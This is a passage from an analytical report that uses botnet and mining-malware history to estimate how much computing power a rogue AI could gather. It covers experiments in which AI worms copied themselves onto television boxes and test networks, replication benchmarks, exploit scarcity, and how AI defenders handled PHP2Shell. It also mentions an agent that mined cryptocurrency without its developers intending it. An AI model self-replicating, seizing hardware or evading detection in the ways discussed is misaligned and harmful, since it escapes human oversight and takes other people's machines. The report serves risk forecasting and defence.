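| DLoad.asia (main part), from 2011 | Over 100,000 addresses | Peak of over 100,000 MH/s | About 1 MH/s |
| Zenica, by 2013 | Over 312,000 addresses | About 170 bitcoins in three months | 0.0005 bitcoins in three months |
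| ZeroAccess, 2013 | 1.9 million machines | $2,165 a day, calculated | 0.1 cents a day |
| Smominru, early 2018 | 526,000 machines | $8,500 a day | 1.6 cents a day |

DLoad.asia's yield per address was about a quarter of BMControl's yield per machine. Address churn could explain the whole difference, so the figures don't show that DLoad.asia had weaker computers.

ZeroAccess controlled 1.9 million computers on a typical day, according to SecurityWeek. Symantec's researchers tested bitcoin mining on old office hardware. The test computer drew 136 watts while mining and 60 watts when idle, a difference of 1.82 kilowatt-hours a day. Across 1.9 million machines, that came to about $561,000 of electricity a day, Silicon UK reported. The bitcoins mined each day would have been worth less than half a percent of that.

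This was an estimate of what the botnet could have mined. Symantec's Vikram Thakur told CoinDesk (2013) that ZeroAccess had dropped its mining module that April, months before the calculation. Huang and colleagues did find some mining as late as November, perhaps on machines that still had the old module, but at less than 1,000 MH/s. The peak they measured, in February 2013, was close to 20,000 MH/s, about what 5,000 low-end computers could produce. They had found only one of the payment addresses the botnet used at that pool and suspected there were others. Dividing the peak rate by 1.9 million machines would therefore give far too low a yield per machine.

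ZeroAccess's operators had a good reason to give up mining. Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that the botnet cost online advertisers more than $2.7 million a month. That is about $90,000 a day, over 40 times Symantec's figure for mining, although the operators probably did not receive all of it. The botnet's internet addresses were worth far more than its processors, as in the television-box botnets of 2025 and 2026.

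Smominru mined about 24 coins a day of Monero, a currency better suited to ordinary computers. Its income per machine was about 15 times the figure calculated for ZeroAccess, but the two botnets mined different currencies at different prices, so the difference is weak evidence about their hardware. The count of 526,000 may also include machines that had already left the botnet. If a quarter of the machines counted were active, as was roughly true of Torpig over ten days, each active machine earned about six cents a day. Akamai later published a count, based on the attackers' own logs, of 90,000 machines infected in one month. That count covers new infections in a different period, so it cannot be used to determine how many machines were active in early 2018.

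### Mining malware and Monero

Mining the cryptocurrency Monero takes memory as well as processing power, which removed much of the advantage of specialised chips. Ordinary computers could therefore still earn money mining Monero after they had become useless for mining Bitcoin. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) measured how much Monero criminals had mined with malware.

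"A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem" analyzed 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, of which about 1.2 million were mining programs or related files. It grouped samples that shared features, such as a payment address, into campaigns, and used data from the main mining pools to find how much each address had been paid. The 2,235 campaigns with recorded payments had mined about 741,000 Monero, or 4.37 percent of all Monero in circulation. The paper estimates that these coins were worth about $58 million, but the figure is uncertain because it was not known when the criminals had sold them.

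The true total was probably higher. The researchers found 4,980 accounts belonging to mining malware at one popular pool that published no payment records. They also counted only malware installed on computers, not mining by web pages in visitors' browsers.

The ten largest mining campaigns mined 441,305 Monero, more than all the others combined, and the largest alone mined 163,756. About 90 percent of the campaigns mined fewer than 100 Monero each.

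Dollar figures are an even less useful measure of computation for Monero than for Bitcoin. One campaign mined 20,694 Monero worth about $38,000, while another mined 23,300 worth about $2 million. The coins differed in value because the pools paid them out at different times.

A mining pool operator told the researchers how many internet addresses had mined for two of the largest campaign's payment addresses. One payment address had received 363 Monero from 5,352 internet addresses, and the other had received 1,284 Monero from 8,099. The yield per internet address was 0.07 Monero for the first and 0.16 for the second, a more than twofold difference within one campaign. Some of the difference may come from how long each group of machines had been mining.

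Of the 15 largest campaigns, which each mined more than 10,000 Monero, eight were active for about four years. Most campaigns ended sooner, often when Monero changed its mining method and operators had to update the software on every infected machine. About 72 percent of campaigns had stopped by the first such change in April 2018, and about 96 percent by the third in March 2019, although some may only have been slow to update. Campaigns may have kept control of their machines after they stopped earning, so these figures measure only how long the income lasted.

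The 4.37 percent figure is a share of the coins mined in one currency, not of the world's computing power, and most computers never mined that currency. In Bitcoin, where professional miners invested in specialised hardware, the botnets' share stayed below half a percent. AI computing is more like Bitcoin in this respect, because most of it is done on expensive chips that few households own.

### AI servers and the world stock of AI chips

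Criminals have also hijacked servers used for AI and stolen access to cloud AI services. Only the servers count toward a forecast of a rogue AI's computing power, because stolen access doesn't give the AI control of any more hardware.

One AI server can be more useful to a rogue AI than many household devices. A standard server has eight H100 chips, and a 122-billion-parameter model has run on two, so one server could run about four copies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip estimates cites a 2023 price of about $34,000 per chip for a complete server, or roughly $270,000 in total. At that price, an owner has a strong reason to notice unauthorized use.

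Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips using a unit called the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's value in this unit by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the same number for an H100. (These operations are simple arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a common format for running AI models.) Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. In Epoch's sales table, the older A100 counts as about 0.3 and the H20, a weakened chip made for China, as about 0.15.

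The unit describes a chip's theoretical performance, which can be quite different from its real performance. Epoch's estimates of the number of chips are also uncertain, typically by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reported in November, the total had probably passed 30 million by late 2026. In the third quarter alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. A server with eight H100s has about one two-millionth of the January total capacity.

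Nobody has published a way to convert a hash rate into H100-equivalents. Mining Bitcoin and running an AI model use different kinds of arithmetic, so a chip can be excellent at one and useless for the other. Epoch's total also leaves out gaming cards, home computers and television boxes, so it would exclude most machines in the botnets described so far, even though some of them could do a little AI work.

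Judged roughly by electricity use, ZeroAccess, one of the largest botnets of its day, would have been small compared with a single AI company, even running at full power. If all 1.9 million of its computers had drawn 136 watts, like Symantec's test machine, they would have used about 260 megawatts. OpenAI had about 1,900 megawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or around seven times as much. The difference in useful computation would be far greater, because a modern AI chip does much more AI arithmetic per watt than an old office computer.

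AI chips are also concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In September 2026, 86 data-centre sites held an estimated 44 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Botnets have mostly grown by collecting poorly maintained machines from many owners, so their growth rates are weak evidence about how fast anyone could take over hardware that belongs to a handful of companies.

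### Independent guesses and connected work

Mining is unusually easy to spread over many computers. A pool gives each machine its own range of guesses, and the machine reports back every few minutes. No machine has to wait for another, and if an owner switches one off, only that machine's unfinished work is lost. A thousand slow computers can therefore do about as much mining as one computer that is a thousand times faster.

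An AI model too large for one machine's memory can't be split into separate jobs the way mining can. Each machine has to hold part of the model and pass its results to the next one for every word the model produces, so one slow or missing machine can hold up all the others. BMControl's 16,000 home computers reached 60,000 MH/s by doing many small jobs separately, which is not evidence that they could have run one large model together at a useful speed. Mining yields are a better guide for models small enough to fit on one machine, because each copy can work alone.

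Even mining lost some work to delays, because results still on their way become worthless when another pool completes the batch first. Huang and colleagues found that 34 percent of the results from Fareit, a botnet with a total hash rate of about 50,000 MH/s, arrived too late. Their own 4.6 MH/s desktop lost 24 percent at the same kind of pool, and an 18 MH/s computer lost 14 percent. They concluded that the average Fareit machine was slower than their desktop, assumed a rate of 4 MH/s, and estimated that the botnet had about 12,500 machines. Slow connections could also have caused some of the delay, in which case the botnet had fewer, faster machines.

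## Can the machines found in botnets run a capable AI?

A group of cheap television boxes can run a fairly capable AI model, but very slowly. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which 15 boxes together ran a model with 26 billion parameters, producing about one word every three or four seconds. The same team estimates that Kimwolf, a botnet of some two million devices, has only about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips.

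### What fits in memory

At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 26-billion-parameter model needs about 52 gigabytes of memory. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, which makes a model smaller but somewhat reduces its quality. At half a byte per parameter, the same model needs about 13 gigabytes. The boxes in Anthropic's experiment had 4 gigabytes each, so none of them could have held it alone.

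A single device with 4 gigabytes of memory can run a much smaller model. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a quantised 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer with that much memory, where it took up only 768 megabytes. Saxton gave the model some rules and let it operate only three named devices. It followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This was one evening's test of one model, but it gives some idea of how unreliable a model of this size can be.

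The largest models are far too big for the machines found in botnets. Some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). At two bytes per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 125 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each.

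Small models are improving, however. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) used the test scores of more than 5,000 language models to track the model size needed to score well, and found that abilities that once required the most advanced systems had spread to models that run on consumer devices. An old television box can therefore run a better model each year with the same hardware.

### Why household devices are slow

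Speed depends largely on how fast a machine can read its memory. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the machine has to read the parameters it needs from memory, so:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the parameters used for each token

If a model uses 2.5 gigabytes of parameters for every token, a device that reads 5 gigabytes a second can write at most two tokens a second. An H100 reads more than 3,000 gigabytes a second, so its limit for the same model would be over 1,000 tokens a second.

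Devices that share one model also have to pass results to each other for every token. These results are small, so the delay on the connection usually matters more than its capacity. If sending a result from one home to another takes 40 milliseconds, the transfers for a model split over 15 homes take 0.6 seconds per token. The model couldn't reach two tokens a second even if the devices calculated instantly. A 5-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 2,500 television boxes, and the transfers alone would take 100 seconds per token.

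Owners also switch their devices off. If each device has a 5 percent chance of dropping out in a given hour, the chance that all 15 stay connected for that hour is 46 percent. When a device drops out, the group has to find a replacement and load the missing part of the model onto it, unless it already has spare copies of each part on extra devices.

Home computers do much better at work they can do separately. In April 2020 Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, announced a capacity of about 2.4 exaflops, or 2.4 billion billion calculations a second. That was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. But the project gives each volunteer a separate piece of work, as a mining pool does, so its total is a poor guide to how well the same computers could run one large model together.

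### Anthropic's experiment with television boxes

The 15 boxes in the Anthropic study were off-brand Android models that cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. The same kind of device makes up most of the recent television-box botnets. The researchers used both quantisation and splitting to run models on such hardware, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica.

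According to Saxton, the 15 boxes produce 0.39 tokens a second, or about 25,000 words a day if they never stop. In Tom Davidson's estimate for OpenAI, each copy of GPT-4 produced ten words a second, about 34 times as fast. An AI agent also needs many more tokens than appear in its results, because it writes out its reasoning and commands. A job of 50,000 tokens would take the 15 boxes about a day and a half.

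Boxes in a real botnet would probably be slower still. The researchers owned all 15 and could keep them switched on and well connected, whereas infected boxes are in different homes and their owners use them to watch television.

The study also tested whether a model could adapt to unfamiliar hardware. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Household devices differ so much that people who write ordinary malware have to prepare their software for each kind in advance, and they can't use a device they didn't prepare for. An AI that could adapt to new hardware itself might be able to use a larger share of the machines in a botnet. However, getting a model to run on a device is a separate task from breaking into it, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

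These results weaken the older assumption that household devices are useless for AI. That assumption seemed safe when a useful model needed more memory than any such device had. A forecaster could then set the usable compute per host, c, to zero for a botnet of television boxes and ignore its size. Now c is above zero for at least some of these boxes, so the number of boxes matters, although it takes a great many to provide much compute.

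### How much computing power two million boxes have

The comparison with Kimwolf gives a rough value for c. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports the estimate that a network of Kimwolf's size would have about the computing power of 40 H100 chips. Dividing by the number of devices gives:

40 H100s ÷ 2,000,000 devices = 0.00002 H100s per device

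About 50,000 devices equal one H100. The count of two million devices could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the real Kimwolf could equal about 20 to 80 H100s.

Memory is much less of a constraint. Fifteen boxes with 4 gigabytes each have 60 gigabytes in total, three-quarters as much as an H100. A botnet of this kind can therefore hold many models but can run them only very slowly.

At the 2023 price of about $34,000 per chip, 40 H100s in complete servers would cost about $1.4 million. That is a lot of money for most criminals but very little for an AI company. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, so one of the largest botnets on record would have increased the total by less than 0.0003%.

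Even this comparison probably overstates what the boxes can do. In the replication experiments mentioned earlier, a 122-billion-parameter model ran on two H100s, so 40 H100s could run about 20 copies at a normal speed. The boxes would have to split a model that size into far more pieces, with a delay between each piece and the next. They are better suited to running many copies of smaller models, which would be slower and less capable.

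The figure for Kimwolf applies only to botnets of similar devices. Conficker infected Windows computers and Smominru mostly servers, and such machines now generally have more memory and faster processors than a television box. Some home computers also have gaming graphics cards, the best of which could already run quite capable models in 2025. As with the Bitcoin botnets, a small share of the machines could supply most of the computing power. A forecaster would therefore need to know how many infected computers have these cards, and ordinary infection counts don't include that information.

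### What the replication test showed

A rogue AI would also have to install itself on new machines. Anthropic tested this separately, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed an AI worm on one of them and gave it the task of finding the others, copying itself to them and setting up a working model on each.

Nolan reports that only one of the open-weight models tested could do all of this. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and was larger than the model that had run on the television boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The study therefore showed that cheap devices can run a small model and that a larger model can spread through an easy test network, but it did not show any model spreading across real television boxes while running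 on them.

The test was easy in several ways. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the target machines required no login, that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, and that the programs had explicit instructions to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and he added that it still failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed.

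Kurtzer is right that the experiment is not evidence of a working AI worm on household devices. But the researchers had described their results as an upper bound, and Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". A missing login is also more realistic for cheap television boxes than for a company's servers, since manufacturers have often shipped household devices with weak security. Because the model had explicit instructions, the test measured whether it could spread, not whether it would try to without being told.

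The prediction that small models will soon manage the whole process is an extrapolation. Zhou and Freeman measured how fast small models had been improving and estimated that, if that rate continued, small models would match the successful larger model by the end of 2026. They suggested that AI worms carrying a small model might be possible "soon after". Osman's forecast that a model on a single gaming card would take about 18 months to match a leading open model implies slower progress. The forecasts aren't directly comparable, however, because Osman's is about general ability, and a model could learn to complete one kind of task long before it caught up in that.

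One result suggests that small models might need less improvement than their first attempts imply. When the models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. These rates cover only the setup task, not a full attempt to spread.

### Slow copies and short infections

Zhou and Freeman expect an AI worm of this kind to double in days, and Stanciuc reports that each copy would take a day or more. Mirai doubled every eight hours or slightly less, on average, over most of its first day, and Code Red doubled in under an hour early on. An AI worm on household devices would therefore start much more slowly than the best-known worms, though faster than BadBox, which grew mainly through sales of infected boxes.

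Slow copying also makes it harder for a worm to survive. It can grow only if each infected host, on average, produces more than one new host before it is lost:

copies per host ≈ average length of an infection ÷ time needed to make a copy

Mozi's infections lasted about two days on average in 2025. At that duration, a worm that took one day to copy itself would produce about two copies per host and grow, while one that took three days would produce about two-thirds of a copy per host and die out. A slightly faster model or device could be enough to change the result.

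The division is also somewhat too favourable to the worm. Half of Mozi's infections lasted less than 10.5 hours, so the worm would lose many hosts before they had finished a single copy. If the model is split over several devices, losing one can interrupt the whole group. But Conficker often stayed on machines for months or years, and an AI worm that lasted as long could spread even if each copy took several days.

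A worm that has to move a whole model is easier to detect than one that only moves a small program. Sending a 13-gigabyte model over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take nearly an hour and a half. Stanciuc counts this among the defenders' advantages, because television boxes and ovens do not normally exchange large files. Internet providers could notice the traffic and quarantine the customers it came from. It is less certain that they would, because many of them did little about Conficker.

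If the worm did become established, defenders could not stop it by seizing a control server, because it would not have one. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommended preparing for "a world where they are here to stay" as well as making devices harder to infect.

### Replication tests on more powerful machines

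Earlier tests mostly concerned AI agents with access to better hardware. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, uses 86 tasks to test four abilities an agent needs to replicate: obtaining resources, copying its model's parameters out of where they are stored, installing itself on new computers and staying there for a long time. The institute found that the leading models of the time did not pose a credible threat, although they succeeded at many parts of replication and were improving rapidly.

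The models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for instance at navigating the websites of companies that rent it. They struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. The UK AI Security Institute also cautioned that a model able to do every task separately might still fail at the whole process.

If replication takes ten independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 75 percent of the time will complete all ten in about 6 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, it will complete all ten in about 82 percent. Moderate progress on individual steps can therefore produce a sudden improvement in the overall success rate, and a low overall score is not a reliable sign that a model is far from succeeding.

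In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, published tests in which AI agents broke into other computers, copied an AI model onto them and used the copy to continue the attack. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success rates rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year. The researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers (Euronews, 2026).

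Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, believes the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. But in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing companies' defences, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and says the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Another expert, Watkins, told Live Science that a full language model is much harder to copy than a small worm and that the most powerful models currently need too many resources to replicate.

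Both objections are strong for the largest models and for well-defended networks. They are weaker for small open-weight models on neglected machines, because there is less data to transfer and fewer people are watching. But those machines also supply the least computing power, so an agent would have to trade ease of takeover against usefulness.

An experiment in June 2026 combined the two kinds of machine. A worm using an open-weight model spread inside a closed test network built by a team from the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, the Vector Institute and the software company ServiceNow. Infected devices too weak to run the model sent their questions to infected machines with graphics chips, according to the Toronto team's overview on its website, CleverHans. In *Import AI 467*, Clark credits the team with a prototype that can sustain itself on the machines it infects.

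In a network like that, a television box could help the worm spread without running any part of the model. It would count as a host but add nothing to the usable compute, which would depend entirely on how many machines with graphics chips the worm had found. O'Reilly's doubts about Palisade's tests also apply here, because a closed network built for an experiment may lack the monitoring that a real network has.

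### Accidents and real-world cases

In all of these tests, researchers gave the AI its task and supplied the machines. There is much less evidence from outside laboratories. Criminals control millions of television boxes but hardly use the boxes' processors. Nobody had confirmed a case of a rogue AI by June 2026, and Anthropic's researchers still knew of no complete rogue replicator in October.

Live Science mentions an AI agent that mined cryptocurrency although its developers had not intended it to. This shows that an agent can use hardware in ways its owners did not choose, but it would be evidence of growth only if the agent also gained and kept control of additional machines.

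## Where does the comparison break down?

Botnet figures could lead a forecaster to underestimate how fast a rogue AI would gather computing power, because an AI agent could find weaknesses that no botnet operator knew about. They could also lead to an overestimate, because defenders now have AI as well and the best-known botnets are unusually large. As noted earlier, host counts exaggerate the computing power because most infected machines are poor hardware for AI, and takedown records exaggerate the losses because seizing a control server would not stop software that runs itself. The table lists six more differences.

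| Difference | Botnet figures are probably | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most botnets relied on a few known weaknesses, while an AI agent might find new ones | Too low | Human operators also added new weaknesses, though more slowly |
| The fastest worms date from a time of weaker security | Too high | Many cheap devices are still badly protected |
| Defenders have AI too | Too high | Fixes reach many machines late or never |
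| A working AI model is easier to notice than an idle bot | Too high, mainly for how long infections last | Mining botnets also worked their machines hard, and some lasted for years |
| Famous botnets are the ones that succeeded | Too high | If there are many attempts, the largest one matters most |
| Many operators had reasons not to grow | Too low | A rogue AI might also have reasons to stay small |

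### A ceiling set in advance

Most worms broke into machines through a short list of weaknesses chosen before release, so they could infect only machines with those weaknesses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that patching could therefore halt earlier worms. The worm in the paper's June 2026 experiment, in which weak machines sent their queries to machines with graphics chips, used an AI model and so did not depend on a single weakness. Lie, an expert quoted in Scientific American, says that such a worm "can learn", whereas earlier ones could only follow their designer's instructions.

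If a rogue AI could find new weaknesses outside a laboratory, botnet figures would underestimate its growth, especially the maximum number of hosts it could reach. The logistic equation treats the number of vulnerable hosts, N, as fixed, but N would rise each time the AI found another weakness. The AI might also get better at finding weaknesses as it grew. Extra hosts did not help a botnet's operator find them, but a rogue AI could use extra hosts to run more copies of itself, including some that search for weaknesses.

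Conficker and Mirai both grew again when new versions reached more machines, so the botnet record already includes adaptation at human speed. Each then levelled off again, which suggests that an adaptive worm might grow in steps rather than without limit. An AI agent could shorten the time between steps, but the size of each step would depend on how hard it is to find a weakness that many machines share.

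### The rare exploit

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to get into a machine. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to a major worm is a shortage of what they call elite exploits, which work on more than 10 million systems, need no action by the victim and give the attacker a high level of remote control. They judge that developing one is much harder than all the other work of making a worm, and the people they surveyed broadly agreed.

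Their main evidence is the leak of EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it in April 2017. North Korea used it in the WannaCry worm the following month, and Russia used it in NotPetya in June. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms since 2009 in the list of major attacks that Halstead and Righetti rely on. By comparison, the part of such a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000.

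Two worms are a small sample, and the exploit was not the only obstacle. After EternalBlue leaked in April 2017, anyone could get it, yet no lone hacker released a comparable worm in the next two months, and even North Korea's had numerous errors in its code. Halstead and Righetti accept that a worm might cause great damage without an elite exploit, for example if it could change its own code after release. They left such worms out of their study, along with worms that build botnets. Their results therefore help estimate how often large outbreaks might happen and how far they might spread, but not how much computing power an attacker would hold afterwards.

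WannaCry gives some idea of how many more computers an attacker could infect by using a new weakness. The worm infected about 230,000 computers in the seven hours before its kill switch worked, and the number doubled about every 1.2 hours. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Without the patch, about 400 million computers would have been vulnerable, around 1,700 times as many as WannaCry infected. If the worm had kept doubling at the same rate, it would have reached all of them about 13 hours later.

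Halstead and Righetti do not trust that extrapolation, because growth would have slowed as uninfected machines ran out and defenders would have had time to disconnect their systems. They compare it with scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, in which a severe worm encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers, about 2 to 4 percent of the world's total. The Lloyd's worm travels by email, so a worm that spread without any action by its victims might infect more. Even 30 million computers is about three times the size Google gave for BadBox 2.0.

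### Fewer worms since 2005

Forecasts that use the fastest growth rates on record need to account for the age of those rates. Researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of major worms has 17 entries, 13 of them from 1999 to 2004. Halstead and Righetti attribute eight of those 13 to individual hackers, some tentatively. The four later worms (Storm Worm, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya) all came from criminal groups or states.

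Halstead and Righetti think this decline is real and that better security caused it. Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, in response to the worms. A change to Windows XP's update settings the next year raised the share of up-to-date users from 5 to 90 percent. Email filters also improved, which mattered because most early worms travelled by email. In one sample of malware, the average program took about one month of a person's work to write in 2000 and about ten months in 2018.

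Slammer and Code Red therefore probably spread too fast to be a good guide to well-maintained computers today, though they may be a fairer guide to neglected ones. Mirai appeared more than a decade after the decline began and infected hundreds of thousands of devices, many of which still had their factory-set passwords. It isn't among the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list, which covers only attacks that reportedly caused very large losses. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect a move from office computers to household devices, whose infection costs companies less.

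### The GovAI survey

AI could reverse part of the decline if it gave ordinary hackers an ability that few people outside governments have had. Halstead and Righetti estimated how much this would matter. They divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they multiplied the probability that its members could launch a data-damaging worm within a year by the probability that at least one of them would want to. If p₁ is the result for the first class, p₂ for the second and so on, then:

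probability of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If two of the classes each had a 10 percent chance of attacking and the others had none, the chance of at least one attack would be 19 percent. Adding the two chances would give 20 percent, because the cases where both classes attack would be counted twice. Halstead and Righetti then multiplied the probability by the damage from one attack, using a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion.

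Researchers compared two scenarios. In the first, AI improved no further. In the second, it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The expected damage from the first major worm was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year higher in the second scenario. When the researchers asked people directly to estimate the total damage from such worms, the median answers were two to five times as high in the second scenario, at tens of billions of dollars a year.

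Few people took part in the study. The first round, in the summer of 2025, had 21 respondents, 13 of them superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight cybersecurity experts. The second round, that winter, had 13 superforecasters and only four experts. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study. Many of the questions were about a hypothetical test result, so nobody will be able to check those answers.

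The forecasts of when AI would reach this level quickly became outdated. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti warn that both dates "now appear conservative", because respondents gave them before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was dramatically better at writing exploits than earlier models. They did not think AI had reached the threshold, since Anthropic had not released a version without strong safeguards, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it. The damage estimates are less outdated because they assume that the ability already exists.

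The study suggests that a rogue AI might have an ability that nearly all botnet operators lacked. If so, it could reach more machines than ordinary botnets would suggest. But the study's estimates don't account for the benefit to defenders, who could use the same ability to find and fix flaws.

### Defenders with AI

If defenders find and fix flaws first, attackers have fewer vulnerable machines to exploit. A test of this came in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Under the right conditions, either flaw could let an outsider run code on a web server.

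The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how the flaws came to light. A developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. The security firm Calif began an audit in July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme. On August 11 it reported that attackers could use the flaw to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Word leaked two days before the fixes were due, so the developers published them early, on October 21. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

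Attackers first tried to exploit the two flaws, nicknamed "PHP2Shell", on October 17, four days before the fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Operators of a Mirai botnet also tried the flaws, and *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) found no confirmed success by October 23.

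SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of October 26, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation attempts from over 600 addresses, but there was no widespread exploitation. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had seen 35 attacks succeed, all against decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency because it could not confirm the connection.

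Real victims appeared soon afterwards. On October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and that hackers linked to China had breached a network connected to the US government. Two days later, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Later coverage was less consistent. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) had a headline about an exploit that "ravages servers", while *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. The 24 firewalls are a tiny number compared with the machines in any of the large botnets.

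It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. Whittaker gives much of the credit to the maintainers, who sent fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, and some to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Amazon saw some attacks before the release, and Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

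The timing is less reassuring than the outcome, because ten weeks passed between Calif's report and the public fixes, while Code Red needed less than a day to spread. A rogue AI that found the same flaw in August would have had ample time to use it. Calif and OpenAI reported the flaw separately on the same day, so others with similar tools could presumably have found it too.

Publishing a fix does not end the danger. Many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP, and *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw in November. A fix can also help attackers, who study it to learn what it repairs. When the makers of WordPress, a program for running websites, fixed a flaw in July 2026, the first probes arrived the next morning. *wp2shell in the Wild*, by ELLIO, a security company that runs decoy machines, puts the time from fix to mass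 exploitation at under 48 hours.

Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving defenders a four-month head start with a new AI model. The median respondent in each group expected this to reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. The PHP case supports their doubt, because the developers took more than two months to publish a fix, and owners then had to install it.

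AI-assisted defence probably means that botnet figures overestimate how fast a rogue AI could gather computing power from large web hosts and other well-run systems. It makes much less difference to devices that nobody updates, or to television boxes that leave the factory with malware installed.

### How noticeable an AI would be

A bot waiting for orders uses almost none of its host's processing power, but an AI model fills much of the memory and keeps the processor busy while it works. This makes the machine slower and hotter and increases its electricity use. In Symantec's test, for example, bitcoin mining more than doubled a computer's power use. A company that rents its servers might also notice the extra usage on its bill.

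Modern security software looks for unusual activity as well as known malicious code. Halstead and Righetti think it might notice even a single device that scans a network or sends a large amount of data, which could limit future worms even if they used unknown flaws. They add that it is hard to judge how effective the software would be without knowing how a future worm would work. If they are right, a rogue AI would lose hosts faster than Conficker did, and estimates based on botnet records would overstate how long it could keep them.

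Mining botnets are the best evidence against this view, because they also kept processors busy. Several of the largest Monero campaigns lasted for years, which shows that heavy use of other people's processors can continue for a long time. But a campaign can outlast its individual infections by infecting new machines, so its length doesn't show how long each owner failed to notice. Machines that can run a capable AI model are usually more expensive and better monitored than the ones those campaigns used, so a rogue AI would probably have less time on them.

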